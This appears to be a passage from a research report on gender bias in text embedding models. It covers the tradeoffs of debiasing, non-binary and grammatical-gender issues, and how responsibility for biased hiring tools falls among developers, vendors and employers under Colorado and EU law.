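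The theorem treats any disagreement with the recorded answers as error, which is a real loss only if those answers are right. If past recruiters underrated women, a system that disagrees with them may make better decisions. The minimum error is zero when equal shares of women and men are qualified, and the theorem doesn't apply to an employer who wants equal error rates instead of equal selection rates. As *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out, that goal doesn't rule out a perfect predictor, however much the groups differ.

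### Measured losses

Zhao and Gordon also trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether people earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They then added adversarial training at four strengths.

| Strength | Overall error | Women's and men's error rates added | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
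| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

A debiasing strength of 5 removed more than four-fifths of the gap and added only 0.9 points of error. Going from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. Judging by the published figures, the highest strength raised the error rate for both women and men, from 8.0% to 12.4% for women and from 19.5% to 23.6% for men.

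Those inputs were census records, not embeddings, but losses also vary widely with text. Reweighting the Backpack model barely affected its search rankings, while adversarial training on Dutch CVs made the system miss many more of the industries people were interested in. The loss also depends on the method. At similar levels of gender leakage, Simai and colleagues' eraser kept much more information about professions than Obliviator did.

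### Searches that need gender

Chen and colleagues give "pregnancy" and "ovarian cancer" as examples of searches that should favour documents about women. They argue that swapping the gendered words in a document shouldn't change its rank for "how to become CEO" or "salary negotiation tips". A model that has lost all gender information can't treat the two kinds of search differently.

An engineer can avoid some of this loss by keeping the original vectors and removing gender only from certain queries. Changing the query alone is enough when the search engine ranks by dot product. The system then has to separate queries where gender should be removed from those where it should be kept, and "maternity leave for managers" belongs in both groups.

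### People outside two categories

WEAT and hard debiasing both rely on female and male words such as "she" and "he". Making "nurse" equally close to those two words doesn't determine how close it is to "they", or to a neopronoun (a newer gender-neutral pronoun) such as "xe".

The more basic problem with neopronouns is that models barely learn them. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) found that the nearest neighbours of "xe" were acronyms and those of "ze" were Polish words. Words for non-binary people had derogatory neighbours. Removing the he/she direction wouldn't fix either problem.

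*Do They Understand Them?* (2025) explains that language models handle neopronouns poorly partly because they often split these words into fragments before processing them. The paper also cites MISGENDERED, a benchmark that tests whether models use the pronouns a person has stated. Models given no worked examples were less than 10% accurate on neopronouns.

*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) measured how models that fill in missing words associate personality traits with five neopronouns. Most showed little or no bias against the neopronouns compared with male or female words, but the ALBERT models showed small to medium biases. The low scores are weak evidence that the models are unbiased, because a model that has hardly ever seen "xe" may have few associations to measure.

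Concept erasure can handle more than two groups, since LEACE works with any number of labels. But it needs labelled texts from each group, and its guarantee is less reliable on new data when there are few examples. Researchers may also not look for bias against nonbinary people. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) notes that many studies of gender bias in language models still consider only women and men.

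### Combinations of gender and race

Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and a system shortlists these numbers:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 30 |
| White | 30 | 10 |

A shortlist could have 40 women and 40 men, and 40 Black and 40 White applicants, even if Black women were a third as likely as White women to be on it. Separate checks for gender and race would not reveal this disparity. Real results can also depend on the combination of gender and race. In Wilson and Caliskan's CV tests, male names did better overall but not among Black names.

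Combining corrections for two biases can make bias worse. *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) reports that hard debiasing with the sum or average of the gender and race subspaces left more intersectional bias than no debiasing. The paper's own method, which combines the subspaces non-linearly, did better than a version built from hand-collected words for the combined groups. This is useful because such words are hard to collect.

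Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) are more optimistic in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias*. They represented pairs of identities by adding or joining their vectors, then reduced these pairs' associations with warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists use to describe stereotypes. They conclude that this is practical for static embeddings and mostly preserves meaning, though the user has to balance stability against performance on analogies.

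A correction for gender alone can also miss people who need it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of the gender pay gap. Part of the gap is a wage penalty for motherhood, so adjusting only for gender may disadvantage men with caring responsibilities.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In Italian, *viaggio* ("journey") is masculine and *gita* ("trip") is feminine. Articles and adjectives change to match the noun, so the two words appear near different word forms even though they mean almost the same thing. Embedding models therefore put nouns of the same gender closer together.

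Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, measured how nouns lean male or female in word2vec. The Italian word for "century" leaned male by 0.073 and the word for "soup" female by 0.079. In English, "manager" leaned male by 0.06 and "nurse" female by 0.10, so the effect of grammatical gender can look like a stereotype.

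They then compared pairs of Italian nouns for inanimate things. The average cosine similarity was 0.442 for pairs of the same gender and 0.385 for pairs of different genders, a gap of 0.057. For the English translations of the same pairs, the gap was 0.009. Hard debiasing set every noun's projection on the gender direction to zero but only narrowed the Italian gap to 0.049.

Changing the training text worked much better. For Italian, this meant putting all the surrounding words into the masculine, and for German, reducing them to dictionary forms. Among the most similar Italian pairs, nouns of different genders had ranked 8,063 places lower in each other's lists of neighbours than nouns of the same gender, and the change cut this difference to 1,789. But this method requires retraining the model and using software that can analyse the language's grammar. The Italian software gave some masculine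 and feminine forms of common words different dictionary forms, which had to be matched by hand.

*Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (McCurdy and Serbetçi, 2020) found that grammatical gender had a larger effect on embeddings than stereotypes about topics did. A WEAT score in a language with grammatical gender may therefore mostly measure grammar, as happened with the Spanish word lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to replace.

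The most recent experiment uses contextual models. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) put about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for inanimate things into neutral sentences. They subtracted the average feminine vector from the average masculine one and removed the resulting direction. They wanted to remove grammatical gender but keep the difference between words such as *actor* and *actriz* ("actress"), which refer to people.

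| Language | Model | Reduction in the gap between masculine and feminine nouns | Gap between occupation pairs that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | BETO | 98% | 92% |
| Spanish | mBERT | 98% | 78% |
| Spanish | XLM-R | 96% | 83% |
| French | CamemBERT | 99% | 78% |
| French | mBERT | 97% | 77% |
| French | XLM-R | 98% | 76% |

The method separates the two kinds of gender fairly well, but it loses up to a quarter of the difference it should keep. Xiao and Li also measured both gaps along a single direction. Gonen and Goldberg's work on English suggests that a classifier could still recover grammatical gender from the rest of the vector, but Xiao and Li didn't test this.

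### Dependence on word lists

WEAT and most methods for debiasing word vectors start from hand-written word lists, and small decisions about those lists can matter more than the mathematics. For example, Ethayarajh and colleagues preserved most of the appropriate gender analogies just by changing the rule for choosing which words to neutralise.

A word list needs more than translation to work in another language. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that the Spanish version of WEAT kept names such as "Amy", which is uncommon among Spanish speakers and has upper-class connotations that the original test wasn't meant to include.

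Language models can now draft a word list, but people still have to check it. Xiao and Li had GPT-5.3-mini suggest nouns and occupations, then removed unsuitable entries by hand, including animals, proper names and nouns whose gender varies. Concept erasure needs labelled examples instead of word lists, but someone still has to choose the categories.

### Should embeddings be debiased at all?

Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipated the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should fix society instead. They replied that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, and that making those systems less biased, or at least keeping them from amplifying bias, could help in a small way to reduce bias in society.

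Caliskan and colleagues argued against debiasing embeddings in a 2016 draft of their paper. "Eliminating bias is eliminating information," they wrote, and "eliminating prejudice takes more thought." They argued that embeddings absorb the full range of human biases, not only the few that researchers list, and that ideas of what counts as prejudice change over time and differ between cultures. Whether an association is harmful also depends on the application. For example, a link between occupations and gender is harmful in a program that ranks job applicants but necessary in one that infers from old job advertisements who did which jobs. They would therefore leave the vectors unchanged and control how each application acts on them, much as people can choose not to act on their own biases.

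In the milder version published in *Science* in 2017, Caliskan and colleagues call their work complementary to that of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and recommend stating explicitly what behaviour is acceptable. In The Register's *Good job, everyone. We're making AI just as tediously racist and sexist* (2017), Joanna Bryson, one of the three authors, gave examples such as not looking at the names on CVs or choosing equal numbers of CVs from women and men.

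In a blog post about debiasing, Bryson (2016) also questioned whether technology companies should be setting new norms for language. The concern is fair, but a company that leaves its vectors alone is still making a choice, because its customers get whatever norms were in the training text.

The computer scientist Hal Daumé III challenged the claim that removing bias removes meaning. In a comment on *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language*, the Princeton CITP post announcing the draft, he accepted that "doctor" is correlated with men but denied that being male is part of what the word means. Bryson answered that a word's meaning is just the expectations people have about its use, but conceded that saying all bias is meaning might go too far.

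Later evidence partly supports Caliskan and colleagues, since changing the task data or debiasing on the final task has usually worked better than debiasing a model in advance. But their draft also said that debiasing would necessarily hurt accuracy, whereas hard debiasing left scores on word similarity and analogies almost unchanged. Their distinction between what a system knows and how it acts is also hard to apply to a search engine that ranks by cosine similarity, because the similarity score determines the ranking. Reducing bias there without changing the vectors requires a separate step that adjusts the results.

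### Who is harmed?

Daumé later co-wrote *Language (Technology) is Power* with Blodgett and others. This 2020 survey of 146 papers on bias in language software, 54 of them about embeddings, found that 16% gave vague reasons for the work or none. Even papers with clear reasons often didn't explain which behaviour was harmful, to whom and why.

Thirty of the papers cited unfair allocation of jobs or other resources as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite effects on tasks such as CV screening as a motive without measuring those effects.

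Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues took up this criticism by testing applications directly, and found that WEAT was a poor guide to bias in them. The later hiring experiments go further by counting how many qualified women a system leaves off a shortlist. This identifies both the harm and the people harmed, even if the CVs are synthetic.

Blodgett and colleagues also recommend that researchers treat stereotyping and other representational harms as harmful in themselves, which gives a reason for debiasing that doesn't depend on hiring. On that view, a search engine that returns stereotyped results does harm even if nobody loses a job, and reducing those stereotypes is worthwhile. But a researcher who makes this argument has to measure the results people see, because similarities between word vectors don't show them.

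## What can the developer fix, and what can only the deploying company fix?

A developer can change what an embedding model learns, but doesn't know whether a customer will use it to rank CVs or to sort recipes. The deploying company knows what it uses the model for and can measure the results, but usually can't change the model. In hiring, a software vendor often stands between the two and has more ways to reduce bias than either.

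### Who can see and change what

An employer may buy a screening tool from a vendor, which buys vectors from an embedding developer, which trained its model on text from many suppliers. Each party sees a different part of the system.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The text it collects | Which text it collects and sells |
| Embedding developer | Training text, weights, its own test results | Training text, weights, what it tells customers |
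| Software vendor | CVs, vectors, its own ranking software | Scrubbing, corrections to vectors, the scoring model, the choice of embedding model |
| Employer | Applicants, recommendations, hiring decisions | The choice of product, its settings, the cut-off score, human review |

A single data supplier has little influence. Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card* reports that the model was trained on about 320 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, code, technical documents and synthetic data. Balancing the numbers of women and men in one collection would barely affect such a mixture, so in practice the developer decides what the model learns from.

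*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes obstacles to measuring bias in hiring. Employers can't inspect a vendor's algorithms and often lack the expertise to judge them. Vendors know little about how their tools perform at each customer. Auditors get limited access to proprietary systems and training data. Platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed hold applicant data that an employer may need to test for bias, but they aren't obliged to share it.

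### What a customer can do with vectors alone

A company that pays for access to an embedding model can still remove gender cues from the text before sending it, correct the returned vectors, train its own scoring model to be fairer, and compare the results for women and men. On synthetic CVs, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys closed most of the recall gap in this way with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, without access to the model's weights.

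Such a customer can't fix other faults. If a model has hardly learned the pronoun "xe", correcting its vectors won't supply the missing meaning. Customers can work around some of the instability that Seshadri and colleagues found by deleting names and standardising line breaks, but they can't anticipate every small change that might move a CV down the ranking.

Customers also have to redo their corrections when the developer replaces the model. *Embeddings*, Google's guide for programmers, states that vectors from gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible, so customers who move from the first to the second must embed all their data again. A gender direction or eraser fitted to the old vectors will be useless on the new ones. Customers also have to repeat any fairness tests, because the earlier results apply to the old model.

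Open weights give customers more options. According to Google's *EmbeddingGemma* overview, the second version of the model is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone fine-tune it. A customer with the right staff can therefore fine-tune it on gender-swapped text or with a debiasing loss, as a developer would. But downloading the weights doesn't reveal the text the model was trained on.

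### Google's 2018 post

A blog post by Packer and three other Google researchers is an early statement of how developers and their customers might share the work. It follows two fictional programmers who build products on ready-made embeddings.

Tia wants to classify film reviews as positive or negative. She has few reviews to train on, so she uses embeddings that other people trained on large datasets she may not be able to see. She plans to pick the embeddings that give the most accurate classifier, but then she runs the reviewer-name test described earlier and finds that the size of the shift depends on which embeddings she uses.

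The shift may be harmless if she only uses the classifier to find a good film to watch, since the films at the top of the list will probably be well liked anyway. It is much more serious if she uses it to pay actors according to their average review scores. She could replace every name with the same token, or use several sets of embeddings and deal separately with the cases where they disagree. She could also retrain the embeddings on data chosen to make them less sensitive to names, which is the only one of these fixes that requires the kind of access a developer has.

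Tamera is building a messaging app that suggests replies. Her software embeds the incoming message and each candidate reply, then ranks the replies by cosine similarity. To test it, she writes questions about 200 occupations and calculates, for each occupation,

bias = sum over questions of [cos(question, "she" reply) − cos(question, "he" reply)]

Suppose "Will the plumber be there today?" has a cosine of 0.71 with "Yes, she will" and 0.74 with "Yes, he will". That question adds −0.03 to the plumber's score, and the app will suggest "he".

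Tamera doesn't mind that questions about waitresses favour "she", but many of the other results bother her. She could retrain the embedding model with a debiasing method or correct the bias in her own classifier. She could also change the interface to offer both a "he" and a "she" reply, except when the message already contains a pronoun, as in "Will she be there today?" Changing the interface would leave the bias in the vectors but stop the app from defaulting to "he" for the plumber. An embedding developer couldn't make this change, because they don't design the app.

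Packer and colleagues conclude that both the creators and the users of models should examine them for bias. They add that the clearest way to find out how an embedding's associations affect an application is to test the application. Later research supports this advice, because it found that WEAT predicts bias in applications poorly. They don't say who should act when the developer's tests and the deploying company's tests give different results, or what a developer owes a customer who lacks Tamera's skills.

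### The case for making developers act

One argument for making developers responsible is that thousands of products may use the same embedding model, so one repair could improve them all. If developers leave the job to customers, many customers will do it badly or not at all. Small companies may have nobody who can fit an eraser or design a fairness test. Jin and colleagues favoured debiasing before release partly because it requires less of customers.

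The transfer evidence weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. Debiasing in advance usually had a small effect on the finished application, and in Kaneko and colleagues' tests bias increased on two of three tasks. A small improvement may still be worth having across thousands of products, but a developer who overcorrects a model passes the new bias to every customer.

Most of these experiments also involved applications trained on labelled examples. A simple CV search has no such training, so task data can't reintroduce the bias, and the vectors determine the shortlist directly, without a scoring model. The argument for acting before release is therefore stronger for search than the experiments on fine-tuned classifiers suggest.

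The case for fixing the model itself is stronger in languages where job titles show gender. Jouanneau and colleagues found a preference for masculine profiles in E5, and deleting pronouns won't remove it when the job title itself is feminine. A customer can rewrite the titles or switch models, but training E5 to treat "développeur" and "développeuse" alike requires access to its weights.

### The case for making deployers act

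The opposing argument is that an embedding model does no harm until someone uses it, and that the right correction depends on the use. One model may serve both searches that need gender and searches that should ignore it. Kim and colleagues' retrieval model, which had to favour women to offset a chatbot's male bias, would not suit a customer running an ordinary search engine.

The other argument is that the training data, such as an employer's past hiring decisions, may carry the employer's own prejudices, and the embedding developer never sees this data. The evidence here supports addressing bias close to the task, since Tokpo and colleagues, among others, achieved more by changing the task data than by general-purpose debiasing alone.

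But the employer can't always make the fixes that are close to the task. When an employer buys a finished product, the vendor embeds the CVs and trains the scoring model, so only the vendor can remove gender indicators from the text and balance the data. The employer can set the cut-off, ask recruiters to check rejected candidates, or buy something else. A rule that puts the whole duty on the employer would therefore make it responsible for repairs that, for the most part, only the vendor can make.

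Employers have the best view of the results because they know who applied and whom they interviewed. But an employer with 30 applicants for one post can't distinguish moderate bias from chance, whereas a vendor could combine results from many customers if its contracts allowed it. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors may lack reliable demographic data or have no legal right to use applicants' data to develop a model.

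Either the developer or the deploying company can test the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or pronoun, which requires no information about real applicants. This shows whether the name or pronoun changes the tool's output, but not whether the tool ranks real women lower because of, say, career breaks.

### When parts that pass separately discriminate together

Testing every component doesn't guarantee a fair system. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a CV parser that ignores gender, a ranking model built to select equal shares of each group, and an employer's cut-off chosen to satisfy the 80% threshold in US guidelines. Each component meets its own standard of fairness, but the standards differ, and the combination may meet none of them.

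Their paper reviews research and regulation and doesn't measure any real system, but arithmetic shows that the problem can occur. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs. A parser passes on 800 of the men and 680 of the women, so the women's rate is 85% of the men's. A ranking model then selects 50% of the remaining men and 42.5% of the remaining women, which is again 85%. Both components clear the 80% threshold, but the final list has 400 men and 289 women, so the women's overall rate is 72% of the men's, below the threshold.

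A cut-off can also create a gap that a vendor's test would miss. Suppose five women score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, and five men score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Both groups average 60, and a cut-off of 60 passes three people from each. If the employer raises the cut-off to 75, one man passes and no women do, even though the vendor accurately reported equal averages and the employer applied the same cut-off to everyone.

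Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if everyone cooperated, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. In their invented example, an employer licenses a screening platform, and eighteen months into the contract the vendor buys the company that developed the platform's matching model. The version in use differs from the one described in the fairness documents. The employer sets its cut-offs on the vendor's advice and accepts the vendor's summary of tests on separate components.

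A recruiter then notices that the system is rejecting some groups at unusually high rates. The vendor blames the cut-offs, and the employer blames the model's weights. Nobody can tell whether the problem began before the takeover. Several parties would have to make changes to fix it, and they have no agreed way to coordinate them.

The argument is more convincing about causes than about results. An employer that knows its applicants' gender can count how many women and men the system rejects without seeing any code. Finding the cause is harder. Engineers could replace one component at a time and rerun the same applications, but Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors may not keep old versions of their models and employers may not record their settings. Recreating the system that rejected a particular candidate requires both.

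Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend testing the components separately and together, at least quarterly and after each vendor update. They also say that employers and vendors should log which version and settings produced each decision, and that their contracts should specify who repairs what and who pays. Vendors should also disclose which definition of fairness each tool is meant to satisfy. Sharma and Molamohammadi call these proposals starting points and have not tested them. Logging seems the best place to begin, because the other measures are much less useful if nobody knows which system was running.

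### What developers tell their customers

Customers can build on a developer's tests only if the developer publishes them. OpenAI used to publish some. While text-embedding-ada-002 was its recommended model, OpenAI warned in its guide that its embedding models encoded social biases. It had found evidence of bias with SEAT and with Winogender, a test of pronouns and occupations. It described two findings. The models associated European American names with positive sentiment more strongly than they did African American names, and they associated negative stereotypes with Black women. OpenAI called the tests preliminary and recommended that customers run their own for their specific uses.

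The 2026 version of OpenAI's guide, *Vector embeddings*, omits that passage and doesn't mention bias. Customers own the embeddings they receive and are responsible for ensuring that the text they send breaks no law or term of use. OpenAI's product page for *text-embedding-3-large* covers prices, limits and uses, and doesn't mention bias either.

Google's guide gives no advice on testing for bias. A notice near the end describes the model as only converting the customer's data into numbers, and states that users "retain full responsibility for the data they input and the resulting embeddings". The rest of the notice covers copyright, privacy and prohibited uses, so Google may not have had bias in mind. Taken literally, though, the quoted statement makes customers responsible for similarities that Google's training produced and that they can't inspect. Eight years earlier, Packer and colleagues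 had recommended something closer to shared responsibility.

*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Google's newest embedding model, gives results for text, code, images, video and audio, but none for bias. Google's specification of the model for cloud customers doesn't mention bias.

Google DeepMind's card for the first EmbeddingGemma, an open-weight model, lists "perpetuation of biases" as a risk. It encourages continuous monitoring and the exploration of debiasing techniques. Its only test results are for general quality, so a customer can't tell from the card in what way the model may be biased, or by how much.

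Cohere gave the clearest warning. On an undated page about its early embedding models, it said that using embeddings in systems that rank CVs is dangerous because of known gender biases. It also published effect sizes of 0.33 for gender and career and 0.40 for gender, mathematics and the arts, but these are hard to use because Cohere attributes them to the Small model in the text and to the Large model in the table.

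A 2024 version of Cohere's *Usage Guidelines* asked customers to document the potential harms of their applications. It also asked anyone who trained a classifier on Cohere's embeddings to give users thorough documentation of how they trained it and how it behaved.

Cohere's page for Embed 5 and older embedding models includes no bias results and no warning about CVs. A similar warning appears in Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, last updated in 2024, but that card covers text-generating models. An engineer who reads only the Embed page could build a CV search without learning that the company once advised against it.

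A customer reading these documents will find no bias test results for the current models, though the companies may still be testing them. Outsiders can supply some of the missing results. Chuthamsatid and colleagues measured gender associations in OpenAI's and Google's vectors, and they needed only to send in words and compare the vectors they got back.

### What MTEB measures

Developers publish scores on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, instead of bias results. Shanbhogue and colleagues list ten types of task in its multilingual version, including search, classification, clustering and matching translated sentences. None of them measures fairness. Some classification tasks involve toxic comments and hate speech, but their scores measure how well a model's vectors help detect such text, not whether the errors fall more heavily on one group.

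Choosing a model by its MTEB rank may even favour models with stronger stereotypes. Across 19 models, Uriot found a correlation of 0.79 between a higher rank and stronger bias, averaged over gender, age and wealth. This may be partly because higher-ranked models represent these concepts better. They were also better at separating pairs such as "she" and "he", and a model that barely represents gender can't associate it strongly with occupations. A low bias score is therefore no reason to prefer a weak model, and a customer comparing two models of similar quality has to test them on its own task.

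## Whom does the law hold responsible?

None of the laws discussed here regulates embedding models by name. They regulate decisions about people and the systems that influence those decisions, so they usually apply to an embedding model only as a component of such a system. In hiring, most duties fall on the employer and the software vendor, and the embedding developer often has few or none.

In an invented case, an employer buys a CV-ranking tool from a vendor. The tool embeds every CV and job advertisement with a general embedding model made by a third company, then ranks the CVs by their cosine similarity to the advertisement. Over a year, 400 women and 400 men apply, and the tool shortlists 60 of the women (15%) and 100 of the men (25%). The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

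### Colorado: when a component maker counts as a developer

Colorado has the law that deals most directly with component makers. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision", such as whom to select for a job. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The act lists ranking and scoring among the ways an output can do this.

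The employer in the example is therefore a deployer, and the vendor is a developer because it sells the tool. The embedding company is also a developer if it designed, marketed, documented or contracted its model as a component of such a tool. It probably meets that test if its documentation recommends the model for matching CVs to jobs, but it has a better argument that it doesn't if the documentation describes only general text search.

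Even a company that meets the test can be exempt. A component maker isn't a developer if it has no "actual knowledge" that someone has integrated its component into a covered tool. Elsewhere the act is stricter, requiring a developer to report any update that it "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to change how the tool performs. Since the legislature used both phrases, a court would probably read "actual knowledge" as excluding what a company should have known but didn't.

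That makes the exception easy for embedding developers to rely on, because they rarely know what each customer is building and may not even know who has downloaded their open weights. It also gives them a reason not to ask customers about their products, because the exception would be much harder to rely on once the vendor had described its CV tool in a contract or support request.

A separate exception protects a developer when an unaffiliated company modifies the developer's technology in a way that changes its intended use. The exception could apply if the vendor fine-tuned a general model to score applicants.

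### What Colorado developers must disclose

Developers must describe to deployers the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, and known limitations and risks. They must also provide instructions for use, monitoring and human review. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions.

The act doesn't require developers to test for gender bias, so a vendor that never compared women's and men's rankings may have no "known" gender bias to report. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new act dropped the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care, along with its impact assessments and risk-management programmes. According to another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, the attorney general asked the public whether developers should have to disclose their tests and the results. The developer duties in the August draft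 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) included no such requirement.

The act also leaves unclear how much an embedding company would have to disclose if it did count as a developer. The documentation duty applies to a covered tool "developed by the developer", which describes the vendor's product better than a model inside it. The August draft tried to connect the two with duties for a "midstream developer", a company that builds someone else's covered technology into its own product, such as an application built on another company's language model. It would have to obtain the upstream developer's documentation, as far as it reasonably could, and pass it on. But if the embedding company isn't a developer under the act, the act doesn't require it to produce any documentation for the vendor to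 collect.

The act should help when models change. A developer must notify deployers of material updates, so a vendor that switched to a new embedding model would have to tell the employer if the switch was likely to affect the rankings. Developers must also keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years. Deployers must keep whatever records they reasonably need to show compliance, which may include the same items. These records would cover part of the logging that Sharma and Molamohammadi recommended, though the act doesn't require anyone to keep a working copy of the old system.

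### Is CV ranking "search"?

The act excludes "search" from its definition of a consequential decision, alongside advertising, marketing, product recommendations and content moderation. It doesn't define "search", so a vendor could argue that a recruiter who types in a job description and gets back a list of CVs is searching.

The argument looks weak for the tool in the example. The exclusion applies to kinds of decision rather than technologies, and choosing applicants for a job is an employment decision whatever software produces the list. The act also exempts tools that organise information for human review, but only if they don't produce a ranking, score or recommendation that materially influences the outcome. That condition would make little sense if a vendor could avoid it by calling its ranking a search. The argument is stronger for a recruiter browsing a public database of profiles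 with no particular vacancy in mind.

### Dividing the blame

Colorado's documentation rules are separate from liability for discrimination, which comes from older state laws such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. When an applicant sues under those laws over a decision that a covered tool influenced, the court must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

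Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000. It finds that the vendor knew about the gap and could have scrubbed the CVs, and that the employer ignored complaints. It might assign 70% of the fault ($70,000) to the vendor and 30% ($30,000) to the employer. The act contains no formula for these percentages, and existing law still determines whether she can collect the full amount from one of them.

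A developer is liable under this part of the act only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If the employer rejected applicants using a tool sold for sorting customer emails, the vendor would have a defence. The embedding company has both that defence and the actual-knowledge exception, so it is the least likely of the three to be held liable.

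The act also voids contract terms that make the employer cover a vendor's damages for the vendor's own discriminatory acts, or that shift the employer's own liability to the vendor. Either party can still buy insurance. A developer can still rely on an indemnity if the deployer used the tool in an unintended way and the developer met its documentation duties.

The ban less clearly applies to the contract between the embedding company and the vendor. It covers contracts between a developer and a deployer, and contracts for using the technology in consequential decisions. The vendor is not a deployer, and a standard agreement for access to an embedding model may not mention hiring. The embedding company might therefore be able to keep an indemnity from the vendor, even though the vendor couldn't demand one from the employer.

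### Colorado's rules on human review

Colorado's new rules make it harder for employers to answer concerns about bias, as they often do, by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article about recruitment, reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, though they were not yet final in early December. Under the adopted text, a rank or score is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision.

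In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the rest of the review. That evidence can include how much time the manager had, what else they examined and whether they had the authority to disagree. The employer cannot rebut the presumption if the manager simply hires the first name on the list.

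Business groups had objected to an earlier version. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, criticised the October draft for applying the presumption whenever the output was consistent with the decision. The presumption would then apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the software, which Crenshaw said confused correlation with causation. The objection has some force, since a good tool and a good recruiter should often agree. But the presumption settles only whether the act covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated, and the employer has much better access than the applicant to evidence of how the recruiter decided.

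The presumption is harder to apply to an applicant whose CV nobody opened. If the recruiter reads only the top 20 of 800 CVs, the employer might argue that nobody reviewed the score of the person ranked 300th. That person could still rely on the act's definition, which includes "constraining" a decision as well as ranking.

Rejected applicants have rights when a covered tool influenced the decision. The employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. Applicants can have incorrect personal data corrected, but not the score. They can also request human review, where that is commercially reasonable. Staney reports that the employer must complete the review within 45 days, without help from AI. These rights may help an applicant whose CV the tool misread, but they are a poor way to find gender bias, because one person's score doesn't show a difference between groups.

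Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. Enforcement is also on hold. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and the US Justice Department later intervened. According to Staney, a court order bars enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The state may therefore be unable to enforce the duties when they take effect on 1 January. Applicants can still sue for discrimination under the older laws.

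### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and it puts most of the responsibility for bias in them on the "provider", the company that places the system on the market. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Under Article 10, the vendor must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. If the vendor trains a scoring model on recruiters' past decisions, those decisions are part of the data it must examine. The vendor can also test the whole tool on CVs, as the hiring studies did. But it can't examine the text used to train the embedding model unless the developer shares it.

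Article 25 addresses this gap by requiring a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the provider. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The vendor could use this to ask for the embedding company's bias tests, or for notice before a model changes. However, the AI Act doesn't specify what the vendor will get, and a small vendor has little bargaining power against a large AI company.

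The requirement doesn't apply to components released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A vendor that downloads an open embedding model therefore can't demand help from its developer. The vendor remains responsible for the finished tool whether or not the requirement applies.

If an embedding model counts as a general-purpose AI model, its developer must also document it for the companies that build on it. Under the indicative test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

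A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 300 million parameters, about the size of EmbeddingGemma, would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Google DeepMind reports training EmbeddingGemma on 320 billion. Larger embedding models may reach the threshold if one counts the training of the language model they started from. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 2 trillion tokens.

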